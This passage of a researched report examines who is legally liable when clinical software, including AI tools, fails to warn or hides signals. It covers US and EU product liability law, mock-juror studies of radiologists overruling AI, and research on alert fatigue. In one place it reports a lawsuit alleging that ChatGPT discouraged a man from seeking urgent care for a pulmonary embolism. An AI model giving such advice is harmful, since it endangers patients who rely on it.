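The negligence claim that Sampson's widow brought against HeartWise failed for several reasons, including the licence. Under it, HeartWise was responsible for processing data and the clinic for diagnosis. The only mistakes HeartWise could have made within that role were entering the numbers wrongly or using inaccurate protocols, and she had alleged neither. She tried to argue that HeartWise had designed the programme badly, but that was not in her complaint, and her experts had not said so. One of them, a cardiologist, testified that the programme suited people in their fifties and blamed the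 clinic for putting Sampson through it at 29, which makes him an out-of-scope patient in this report's terms.

The court did revive the widow's fraud claim against HeartWise. The company's brochure offered a "Total Body Assessment" and described its screening as comprehensive. The family had read HeartWise's website together before booking, and the court held that a jury could find that Sampson relied on it. The court did not consider whether the advertising was false or caused his death, because HeartWise had not raised those points in the trial court.

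The law firm Hogan Lovells gives a more careful account of the negligence ruling in *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, which attributes to the licence only the lack of a duty to interpret scans and make diagnoses. A developer who relies on the case as general protection from liability would be taking a serious risk. The court never decided whether leaving out a full heart scan could be a design defect, so a plaintiff could still plead that claim and find an expert to support it. The maker's greatest legal risk came from its own marketing, as it did for the pharmacy that advertised its interaction checks.

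### Is the software a product?

Product liability claims need a product, and courts have often held that software isn't one. Reed Smith's *Courts redefining software as product generates new risks* gives the usual reasons: software is intangible, companies often license it instead of selling it, and its faults look more like bad service than bad manufacture. If software is a service, the patient must usually prove negligence. If it is a product, the patient may also be able to sue under *strict liability*, which doesn't require proof that the maker was careless.

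Evans and Pasquale argue that FDA regulation could lead state courts to treat software as a product rather than a service. Congress gave FDA power over lists of products, such as drugs and devices, and left medical services to the states. So when FDA regulates software as a device, it has decided that the software is a product. A state court that called the same software a service would imply that FDA had exceeded its powers, and Evans and Pasquale think few courts would do that.

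As long as the cholesterol tool is exempt from device regulation, its maker can argue that the tool resembles professional advice. Adding a potassium alarm that FDA classifies as a device function would weaken that argument, at least for the alarm. This gives the maker a reason to leave the alarm out, in addition to the regulatory one.

But the exemption may not protect the maker for long. In *Fischman* (2026), a federal court predicted that the Texas Supreme Court would treat an electronic health record system as a product, and refused to dismiss the claim. Congress has excluded much electronic record software from the device definition, so a court can evidently treat software as a product even if it falls outside that definition. Hudson (2026), writing on a blog for defence lawyers, criticises the court for predicting an expansion of state law with so little discussion. The plaintiff had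 no lawyer, and the court drew some inferences in the plaintiff's favour.

Outside medicine, courts are moving in the same direction. In 2023, a federal court in California hearing claims that social media had harmed children refused to classify whole platforms as products or services. Instead, it compared each function with tangible property and found a counterpart every time, according to Bexis (2025). In a related ruling in March 2025, the court let negligent design claims proceed under a test based on what the software does, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. Two months later, a Florida federal court let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company had argued that its chatbot was software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Chambers' *Product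 Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the Florida ruling as extending the social media reasoning to standalone AI.

These rulings let cases continue but did not find anyone liable. Hogan Lovells still describes courts as reluctant to treat standalone software as a product when it mainly informs or advises, as the cholesterol tool does. The function-by-function method is also harder to apply when the complaint is about a missing function. A potassium alarm has a clear physical counterpart, the alarm on a bedside monitor, but it isn't clear what a court should compare with an alarm that nobody built.

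Persuading a court that the software is a product might help the patient less than they hope. Evans and Pasquale note that design claims resemble negligence even under "strict" liability, because the plaintiff must usually show a *reasonable* alternative design. The patient would still have to persuade a jury that a cholesterol tool should check potassium.

### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

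The learned intermediary doctrine also applies to makers of medical devices. Ridgely and Greenberg explain in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* that the maker must give the doctor reasonable instructions or warnings about foreseeable risks.

Under this rule, the maker of the cholesterol tool doesn't have to warn patients that the tool ignores potassium, but it does have to warn their doctors. In *Lowe*, Cerner allegedly failed to warn the doctor. The doctrine helps the maker most when the doctor already knew about the limit, because another warning would have made no difference.

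It also helps less when the software keeps information from the doctor. A radiologist can't exercise judgement over a tumour score that never appears on the screen. The maker may still win, but instead of pointing to the radiologist's expertise, it would have to defend its decision to hide the score.

The doctrine also assumes that there is a doctor. In July 2026 a Florida man sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care for a blood clot in his lungs (The News International, *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims*, 2026). A company that gives health advice directly to patients will struggle to argue that warning a professional was enough.

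### FDA clearance as a defence

Federal law sometimes overrides state liability claims, a doctrine called *preemption*. For medical devices, the main rule bars states from imposing safety requirements that differ from or add to federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court used this rule to block claims over a device that had gone through premarket approval, FDA's most demanding review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims over a device cleared through the easier 510(k) process.

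FDA cleared Scaida through the 510(k) process, so *Lohr* favours the patient. Evans and Pasquale conclude that FDA's approach to software would probably leave state claims intact, although they see possible problems if FDA puts high-risk software in its top risk class. The cholesterol tool's exempt drug list is not a device, so preemption does not protect its maker.

The haemorrhage detector's maker might also argue that it could not lawfully add a "possible mass" message without new clearance. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument for generic drugs in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), because generic manufacturers can't change their labels on their own. A court that follows *Lohr* may well refuse to extend that reasoning to a 510(k) device. In any case, the argument would not excuse a missing limitation notice, which the maker could probably have added without new clearance.

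### What a contract can and cannot do

Software companies often use their licences to shift liability onto hospitals. Ridgely and Greenberg describe "hold harmless" clauses that protect the vendor even when the hospital has followed the vendor's instructions exactly. According to Evans and Pasquale, some record-system contracts also restrict public disclosure of safety problems, which makes it harder for other hospitals to learn of a defect.

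A contract between a hospital and a developer can stop them from suing each other, but it can't waive the rights of a patient who never signed it. *Sampson* is consistent with that principle. The Alabama court used the licence as evidence of which tasks HeartWise had taken on, not as a waiver, and found that the widow's complaints were about tasks that were someone else's responsibility.

A clause stating that doctors make all final decisions therefore helps the maker of the cholesterol tool if the patient alleges a bad diagnosis. It helps much less against an allegation that the screen's design misled the doctor, since designing the screen was the maker's job.

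Contracts can still determine who pays in the end. If the hospital has promised to reimburse the developer, the hospital could end up paying for a patient's successful claim against the developer. Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, quotes the head of the Coalition for Health AI describing a standoff between hospitals and leading AI companies over responsibility for AI agents. He said the health care provider is currently liable in most US states. The American Medical Association wants new laws to change that.

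### Why vendors warn too much

Fear of lawsuits has also made vendors warn too often. In their study of software that alerts doctors to drug interactions, Ridgely and Greenberg report that vendors' lawyers advised that any interaction missing from the list could lead to a claim. Vendors therefore included almost everything, and many refused to let hospitals change how severe a warning appeared. Doctors got so many trivial alerts that they stopped paying attention, while the software recorded each one they ignored. *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk* (Greenberg and Ridgely, 2011) had already suggested that too many warnings could increase doctors' liability.

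Little case law supported the fear of lawsuits that led companies to degrade their products. A search for drug interactions in a national database of verdicts and settlements produced 22 results, of which perhaps six to eight were malpractice claims about such interactions. A search for medical malpractice in the same database produced more than 10,000. Ridgely and Greenberg did not know how complete the database was, and vendors may have settled disputes quietly.

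Over-warning may not be the safer legal choice. Ridgely and Greenberg point out that a plaintiff could argue that issuing so many useless alerts that users miss the important one is a design defect. They thought it unclear whether vendors faced a greater legal risk from warning too much or too little.

Product liability law gives vendors a reasonable basis for sending fewer, better-chosen warnings. It requires reasonable warnings and designs, and a risk-utility test can count the attention that each extra alert takes. A vendor can defend leaving out a trivial interaction by pointing to published evidence, a specialist consensus list or its own data on which alerts doctors use, but it has no such defence for leaving out a well-known lethal combination. Government regulation or clinical guidelines that identified the most important warnings would make a shorter list easier to defend, though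 no list would rule out every claim.

The same fear of liability discourages companies from warning about hazards outside a tool's scope. A company that sells interaction alerts has promised to look for interactions, so leaving one out is risky. But the maker of the cholesterol tool has promised nothing about potassium, and if it added a potassium alarm, patients could sue whenever the alarm failed. Cautious legal advice could therefore lead companies to make software that constantly warns about minor problems within its scope but never mentions a deadly one outside it.

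### Could silence be a design defect?

Under current US law, a claim that the cholesterol tool should have checked potassium would probably fail. Virginia requires a product to be reasonably safe for its intended purpose, and this tool's purpose, choosing a cholesterol drug, has nothing to do with potassium. A court might also worry about where the duty would end. The patient's best argument is that potassium is unusually easy to check, and that missing a problem with it is unusually dangerous.

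That argument could become stronger without any change in the law. In *Lowe*, the plaintiff could rely on industry standards and the expectations of reasonable users, including evidence about a competitor's product. If most prescribing tools began to flag critical laboratory results, an expert could testify that doctors now expect these warnings, and a maker whose tool still discarded a potassium of 6.9 would look careless. Complaints from doctors who had assumed the tool checked everything would also count against the maker.

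The software maker may be liable for a missing warning if the tool is meant to display results. Ridgely and Greenberg found one older Minnesota case in which a computerised testing system treated a high result as an error and did not report it to the doctor. The patient's condition went undiscovered, and the patient died. Liability rested on the failure to report the result. The cholesterol tool's maker would face a similar claim if the tool was meant to display the full blood panel but filtered out the potassium result of 6.9 as implausible. The high potassium would effectively be within the tool's scope, because the maker had undertaken to show it.

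Evans and Pasquale treat the choice of training data as a design decision. On that view, a patient could also argue that the maker of the haemorrhage detector should have trained it on enough scans with tumours to tell them from blood. This is easier to argue than that the maker should have built a tumour detector, because the goal would still be to detect bleeds accurately. But better training might only remove the false alarm that gets the radiologist to look at the scan early.

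If the software already computes a *hidden tumour score*, the patient can point to an alternative design in which the maker only had to display it. Whether displaying the score would have been reasonable depends on how accurate it was. If the maker had never tested it, showing it could have sent many healthy people for further scans. If internal tests had shown that high scores usually meant tumours, the maker would need a better reason for hiding the score than the wording of its clearance, especially if it never applied to widen that clearance.

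### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Patients in the EU will soon find it easier to bring a liability claim under Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The old rules still cover earlier products, but a substantial modification, including one made through a software update, can bring an existing product under the new rules. Each member state has to write the directive into its own law. The directive does not apply in Great Britain.

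The directive settles the argument over whether software is a product by expressly including it, whether it runs on a hospital computer or in the cloud. Information alone is still not a product, so the rules do not cover the text of a medical guideline, but they do cover a program that applies the guideline to a patient. The patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused an injury, but does not have to prove that the maker was careless.

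A product is *defective* if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. Courts consider the product's presentation and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, and its interaction with other products. If its very purpose is to prevent harm, as with a smoke alarm, they also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose.

This last factor separates a failed alarm from a missing one. A potassium alarm that does not go off at 6.9 has failed at its only task. The cholesterol list has a different purpose, so the public is probably not entitled to expect it to check potassium. European makers, too, therefore take on a new liability risk when they add an alarm.

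Notices about a product's limitations affect what users can expect from it, but under the directive's recitals, warnings can't by themselves make an otherwise defective product safe. If doctors regularly misread the cholesterol tool's empty screen as an all-clear, a line in the manual might not protect the maker from liability, and redesigning the screen would be safer.

*Disclosure of evidence* could make a large difference to claims about hidden outputs. Once a patient has presented enough facts to make a claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets are protected. A patient whose tumour was missed might obtain the score that the detector calculated that night and the maker's tests of how accurate such scores were. If the maker refuses to comply, the court presumes that the product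 was defective.

A court also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. The first presumption makes breaching the EU's device rules much more serious for a maker. If the haemorrhage detector's maker received 40 reports of tumours labelled as bleeds and did nothing, a patient could argue that the maker broke its duty to reduce known risks, so the court should presume a defect. The maker could then try to rebut the presumption.

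Once the patient has established a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury if the injury is of a kind typically consistent with it. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The recitals give innovative medical devices and machine learning as examples of such complexity. A fixed potassium cut-off may be too simple for a court to relax the burden of proof, but a neural network's tumour score could well qualify.

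The maker's usual defences are also weaker. It can't exclude its liability to the patient by contract. It owes the patient the same amount even if a doctor or hospital helped cause the injury, though it may be able to recover part of the money from them afterwards. It can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes that defence. That argument would fail for the cholesterol tool, because doctors have long known that a potassium of 6.9 can kill. Its maker would have a stronger argument that a tool for choosing cholesterol drugs isn't defective just because it leaves potassium warnings to the laboratory.

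## What clinicians and hospitals risk when a warning is ignored or switched off

AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) reports that US malpractice law holds physicians accountable whether or not they used AI, and that hospitals may share the liability. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall University, told the journal that software companies usually have little exposure, which leaves individual practitioners "holding the bag". So if the cholesterol tool displays a potassium of 6.9 mmol/L and nobody acts on it, the patient's lawyer will probably start with the doctor who closed the message.

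### When an override is negligent

Overriding an alert isn't negligent in itself. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that malpractice claims in both the United States and Germany require proof of duty, breach and causation. A treating doctor clearly has the duty, so most of the argument is about breach. Courts used to rely heavily on customary practice, but now put more weight on what a competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances, with the same knowledge and resources. In the US, a jury usually decides this after hearing experts hired by each side, while in Germany the opinion of a court-appointed expert is often decisive.

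Suppose two doctors each close the message "Potassium 6.9 mmol/L, not acknowledged. Please review urgently." One of them phones the laboratory, learns that the sample was damaged, and immediately orders a new sample and an electrocardiogram. That doctor has a good defence even if the high reading turns out to be correct. The other doctor closes the message to get back to the list of statins, and has almost no defence to the claim of breaching the duty of care. The patient would still have to show that a prompt response would have helped, which is difficult if the patient's heart stopped three minutes later.

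Neither doctor expected a cholesterol tool to check potassium, but that is a poor reason to ignore a laboratory result. Scope matters more for a warning such as "Possible mass on this scan. Accuracy unknown." A radiologist who looks at the scan again, sees nothing suspicious and moves on has probably acted reasonably, even if a tumour shows up a year later. Not looking at all because the software is only meant to detect bleeding would be much harder to defend.

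### How logs become evidence

Clinical software often records when an alert appeared, who opened it and which button they pressed, and in a US lawsuit the patient's lawyer can usually demand those records. Without them, the two sides might argue over whether the doctor knew about the patient's dangerous potassium level. A log showing that the doctor closed the warning two seconds after it appeared at 11:02 would settle most of that dispute. The times also help to prove causation, because if the patient's heart stopped at 15:40, the staff had more than four hours to treat the problem.

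The same log can help a doctor's defense. It may show that the message went to a colleague who had gone home, or that it appeared only after the cardiac arrest. It may also show that the doctor had already closed dozens of worthless alerts that day, though a jury might not accept this as an excuse. A short note such as "sample damaged, repeat sent 11:10" is much stronger evidence than a click on "OK", because it shows that the doctor thought about the warning before overriding it.

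Hospitals have to decide how long to keep AI findings that a clinician rejected. Some keep AI findings permanently on the stored images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, which lists false alarms among the ways AI puts radiologists under stress. The Emory University group described in ACR Bulletin asked whether hospitals should also send rejected findings to the patient's other doctors and release them on patient portals "just in case". The group compared these findings to the marks that older detection software makes on mammograms, many of which breast radiologists dismiss and leave out of their reports.

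If a hospital keeps a "possible mass" flag that a radiologist rejected, and the mass turns out to be real, the record will show that the software was right and the radiologist was wrong. Deleting the flag may also delete the proof that the radiologist checked it. The hospital can defend either policy if it chooses it in advance and applies it to everyone. It cannot defend deleting a flag after a complaint arrives, and US courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence once it expects a lawsuit.

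### What mock jurors think of a doctor who disagrees with AI

Few real cases show how AI changes a malpractice claim in radiology, so researchers have turned to simulated ones. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published the best-known experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) brought it back into the news in November 2026.

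AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes an experiment in which participants read a short account of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed (652 participants) or a cancer (682). The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, which differed only in their information about AI. Participants then answered whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and the researchers counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

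Two versions included error rates. The researchers set the *false omission rate*, the share of the software's all-clears that are wrong, at 1%. They set the *false discovery rate*, the share of its alerts that are wrong, at 50%, so the positive predictive value was also 50%.

| What participants read about AI | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
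| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its alerts are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI correctly flagged an abnormality that the radiologist had missed, the share of participants who sided with the radiologist was about 17 percentage points lower in the bleed case, and 13 or 14 lower in the cancer case, than when no AI was used. When the AI missed the abnormality too, this didn't help the defence much unless participants also learned how rarely the AI made such mistakes. Bernstein suggested to Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, that people tend to think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic to radiologists once they learn that it makes errors.

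Telling jurors the false discovery rate eliminated the penalty in the bleed case. In the cancer case, it lowered the share of jurors siding with the patient by less than six percentage points. With roughly 136 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers thought participants might have seen the two diseases and outcomes as differing in severity. Error rates therefore look useful to the defence, but how useful may depend heavily on the case.

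A radiologist who dismissed an out-of-scope flag might not have evidence of how accurate such flags are. Nobody has measured how often a haemorrhage detector's tumour signals are right, so the defence could tell the jury only that the accuracy is unknown. Jurors might treat that as a reason to forgive the radiologist, or they might assume the software is accurate.

### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's team followed up with a study of the radiologist's behaviour, published in *Nature Health* in 2026. In the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who overruled a correct AI flag and reported no bleeding. The patient then received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. 74.7% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI result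 already visible, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it.

AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may see a single reading as passive deference to the AI. That explanation is odd, because the radiologist overruled the AI in both versions. Jurors may simply see two readings as more careful work. As noted in its abstract, the study also can't separate the benefit of reading twice from that of forming an opinion before seeing the AI result.

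Double reading takes time and doesn't suit every tool. When software moves suspicious scans up the queue, the radiologist knows before the first reading that they were flagged. Double reading is easier with an unexpected "possible mass" warning, because the hospital could show it only after the radiologist has finished looking for masses unaided. Urgent warnings, such as a potassium of 6.9, should be shown immediately.

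### Rejecting good advice

Tacconelli and colleagues studied treatment advice rather than a missed diagnosis. Participants read about Ella, a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either a standard or nonstandard dose, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

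The 1,202 US adults gave their lowest average rating, 4.74, to a doctor who rejected the AI's advice to use a standard dose, and their highest, 5.45, to one who accepted it. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, they rated accepting (5.16) and rejecting (5.03) about the same. The 248 German doctors were more lenient overall but also gave their lowest rating to rejecting standard advice. The US results replicated those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), an experiment with 2,000 adults.

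Prompt review of a very high potassium level is standard care, so a doctor who ignores that warning goes against both the software and ordinary medical practice. Participants rated this combination lowest, but its average score was still above the midpoint of 4, meaning they leaned towards calling the decision reasonable. The tumour flag doesn't clearly fit this scheme because there is no standard response to an untested output.

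### How far the experiments apply

Because participants were randomly assigned, it is fairly safe to conclude that a correct AI flag changed their opinions. The percentages do not predict verdicts, because real jurors hear days of testimony, including from the accused doctor, and deliberate before deciding. A defence expert could use the original scan to show how faint the bleed was. AJMC (2026) also notes that the double-reading study can't predict real outcomes, and that nobody knows whether a second reading would help when AI misses the abnormality too.

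Most malpractice claims never reach a jury. The experiments still matter for those that settle, because lawyers value a settlement partly by predicting what a jury would do. If they believe a stored AI flag makes the radiologist look worse, the hospital may pay more to end the case.

None of these experiments tested an out-of-scope signal. The AI that flagged the bleed was designed to detect bleeds, and Ella's hospital used its AI to recommend chemotherapy. Jurors might discount a tumour flag from software not designed to find tumours. Or they might judge the radiologist more harshly for missing a mass that even a bleed detector found. A new version of Bernstein's vignette could test this by telling half of the participants that the tool was not authorised to detect tumours.

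### What the hospital chooses

Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence, so a hospital can be liable for a careless override by a doctor it employs. In many US states it can also be liable for its own carelessness, such as choosing equipment poorly or setting bad policies. The way it configures a clinical tool could be evidence of such carelessness. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the hospital's default start time was one reason that nobody monitored Michael Taylor's oxygen overnight. The hospital settled before his grandmother sued Cerner, so the judges never ruled on the hospital's liability.

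Suppose a hospital switches on the cholesterol tool's potassium warning and finds after three months that staff had already dealt with nine out of ten of the results it flagged. Switching the warning off may be sensible. The decision will be much easier to defend if the hospital recorded the figures, checked that the laboratory reliably phones the ward about critical results, and told the doctors. A doctor who still expects the warning will take its absence to mean that the potassium is fine, so the hospital will have created a danger that didn't exist before it bought the tool.

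If the vendor doesn't let customers change a warning, the hospital has a better argument that the vendor should be responsible for it. But the hospital chose to buy the product and can stop using it.

Where a hospital uses a tool also affects its legal risk. A haemorrhage detector's alerts may be right 80% of the time in patients who have just had stroke treatment, but only 11% of the time where bleeding is rare. A radiologist sued for dismissing an alert in the second group could tell the jury that 89% of such alerts are false. The hospital would then have to explain why it ran the detector on those patients. A hospital that never counts its false alarms avoids that question, but it deprives its radiologists of the evidence that helped most in the bleed vignette.

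### Running a tool over old scans

The Emory group treated AI run over thousands of old scans differently from AI used on one current patient, partly because reviewing every finding from the old scans may be impractical. Software that hospitals run on old scans is also more likely to be unfinished or uncleared.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital runs an experimental tumour detector over 10,000 old head scans, 1% of which contain a mass that nobody reported. If the detector finds 80% of those masses and wrongly flags 10% of the other scans, it produces 80 correct warnings and 990 false alarms. Checking all 1,070 flagged scans at ten minutes each would take a radiologist about 180 hours. Ignoring the list would leave 80 patients uninformed about a mass, while phoning everyone on it would needlessly frighten 990 people.

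The ACR Bulletin lists factors a hospital might consider, including the AI's accuracy, what it was trained to find, the number of cases, the staff available, the terms of any ethics approval, the age of the scans and whether the patients are still easy to reach. These factors would justify very different responses. For example, a possible tumour on a scan from last month deserves prompt review, while one on a scan from 2009 may have been treated long ago or may no longer be treatable. A hospital could also sharply reduce the number of patients to review by first removing those whose later records already mention the mass.

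The group couldn't say whether hospitals may assume that routine care has already dealt with such findings. That assumption will be right for many patients, but a hospital can't know how many unless it checks a sample. A hospital should settle who will check the flags before it runs the software, while it can still choose a smaller set of scans or a higher cut-off. It has much less freedom once it has a list of named patients.

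### Who doctors, hospitals and device makers want to answer

In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, published a framework for liability when clinical AI harms patients. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework gives doctors, AI developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. The AMA believes doctors can't be the last barrier against harm when others control so much of how AI is built and used. The framework also targets indemnification clauses, which vendors use to pass the cost of lawsuits to their customers, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

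The AMA went further in November, Bettelheim reported, calling for state and federal laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. If an organisation requires doctors to use a particular product and the product's errors cause harm, the AMA wants hospitals, health systems, insurers and vendors to be responsible.

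Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how well AI systems perform, because hospitals can't easily spot flaws in such opaque systems. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, has asked the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI, and to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. This request is about regulation and doesn't address the AMA's argument about who should pay an injured patient.

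Each position gives a different answer for the potassium warning and the tumour flag:

- Under the *AMA's October framework*, the natural reading is that each party answers for what it controls. The doctor would answer for closing a visible potassium warning, the hospital for switching it off, and the maker for hiding a tumour score.
- The *AMA's November policy* is much harder to apply, because it protects doctors who use a product as intended and an out-of-scope warning falls outside the intended use by definition. A radiologist who orders surgery because of an untested tumour flag might lose the protection. One who ignores the flag could claim to have followed the label exactly, but a court might reply that the tumour injured the patient and the product didn't.
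- Under the *hospitals' position*, the developer would be expected to notice that its bleed alarms keep turning out to be tumours. It can't do so alone, because the hospital has the final diagnoses.
- *AdvaMed's position* would leave responsibility for the flag with current device and liability law.

The AMA's demand for disclosure would help most with limitation notices. The AMA has also raised the case of an AI recommendation that looks plausible but rests on incomplete laboratory results that the doctor may be unable to check. The cholesterol tool differs somewhat, because its choice of statin doesn't depend on potassium and the doctor can open the blood results.

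The public may disagree with the AMA about who is to blame. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently see doctors as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Changing that would take legislation, which the AMA has so far only requested.

### Do these incentives favour hiding the signal?

Hiding a correct flag may reduce a radiologist's legal risk, because a radiologist who never sees the flag can't disagree with it. In the bleed vignette, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist disagreed with a correct AI flag, compared with 56.3% when there was no AI. Hiding the flag would have put the radiologist in roughly the same position as having no AI. If the software displayed nothing, the jury might even hear that AI had missed the bleed too.

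But every patient in these vignettes had already been harmed, and a visible warning can prevent harm. Suppose a radiologist would miss lung cancer in 100 patients without help, every patient who is harmed sues, and real juries behave like the mock ones. With no flag, all 100 would sue and about 65 would win. If a flag led the radiologist to catch 30 of the cancers in time, 70 would sue and about 55 would win, even though each remaining case would be harder to defend.

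On the same assumptions, showing the flag reduces the number of lost cases if it prevents more than about 17% of the harm in the cancer case, or 23% in the bleed case. The potassium warning should easily exceed the threshold if doctors read it, because the treatment is standard and works quickly. The calculation leaves out the burden of false alarms, which could be large for an untested tumour signal. Bernstein also worries about *defensive medicine*, in which doctors order extra scans mainly to protect themselves, and "accuracy unknown" is the kind of message that might prompt it.

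The legal incentive to hide a signal is strongest for outputs that are often wrong, which there are also good medical reasons not to show. But a hospital that hides a useful warning to avoid creating a record takes a legal risk, because the decision to hide it is also recorded. The changed setting has a date and a username, and someone has usually discussed it by email first. A lawyer who finds a message such as "turn it off, it only creates liability" can argue that the hospital knowingly left patients in danger. If that argument succeeds, many US states allow punitive damages on top of compensation.

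No experiment has tested how jurors respond to a deliberately hidden warning, but a hospital that hides one would be unwise to expect more sympathy than a radiologist who saw a warning and honestly disagreed with it. Once the patient's lawyer learns of the hidden score, the lawyer will want to know who decided to hide it, and the radiologist who never saw it will have a good defence.

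## What studies show about alert fatigue

Doctors often see too many alerts already, and a hospital that switches off a potassium warning will probably give that as its reason. The decision also assumes that this particular warning would make matters worse, which the research supports less clearly.

Most of the research concerns pop-ups in electronic records, such as drug interaction warnings and vaccine reminders. Van der Sijs (2009), in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, describes alert fatigue as a mental state that sets in when too many alerts use up clinicians' time and energy. Van der Sijs began studying the subject after doctors at a Rotterdam hospital admitted they often dismissed alerts without reading them.

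### Overload or habituation?

Alert fatigue has two main explanations. One is *overload*, in which clinicians receive more information than they have time to sort, so they stop separating useful alerts from the rest. The other is *habituation*, also called desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect as people get used to seeing it.

If alert fatigue comes from habituation, a rare warning, such as a potassium warning that a doctor sees twice a year, should still be effective, but if it comes from overload, the doctor could miss that warning the first time it appears because of all the other alerts that day.

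Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested the two explanations against each other. They used the records of 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York. These clinicians received roughly 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies between January 2010 and June 2013. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

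If overload was the cause, clinicians should have accepted fewer alerts when they had more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts. The researchers couldn't judge more than a million alerts one by one, so they estimated how many were uninformative by counting repeats, which were alerts the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug warnings were repeats.

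Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients or visits made no clear difference, so being busy did not by itself explain the dismissals.

To test habituation, the researchers tracked acceptance of six new reminders month by month. Only one showed the early peak and later decline expected from habituation. It was a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

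These results favour overload, but not decisively. The 30% figure comes from comparing different clinicians, and those who receive more reminders may differ in other ways. Clinicians who got more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit the overload explanation well. Six reminders are also too few to rule out habituation, especially among people who already received about 5,000 alerts a year and whose response rate may already have been too low to fall much further. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

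Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Some failed to notice alerts, while others recognised an alert from its layout and closed it without reading it. Many of the doctors who did this felt efficient rather than tired. Alerts that took effort to understand consistently tired them. This is a problem for an out-of-scope warning, because a doctor who has never seen it before can't recognise it from its layout.

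### Where "49 to 96 per cent" comes from

Articles on alert fatigue often state that clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts. The range comes from a 2006 review that van der Sijs reprinted in a thesis. The review covered literature from 1980 to 2004 and found only nine publications with override rates, all for drug alerts.

The 49% override rate comes from a study of drug allergy alerts published in 2000, and was the lowest in a five-year period during which the rate rose as high as 73%. The 96% rate is for medium-severity drug interaction alerts in American primary care in the last three months of 2000. The range leaves out some lower rates in the same review, including 27% for serious overdose alerts.

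Later papers have quoted these numbers loosely. In 2017 Ancker and colleagues quoted the range in the present tense. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, wrote that clinicians *ignore* up to 96% of alerts, although a doctor may read an alert carefully before overriding it.

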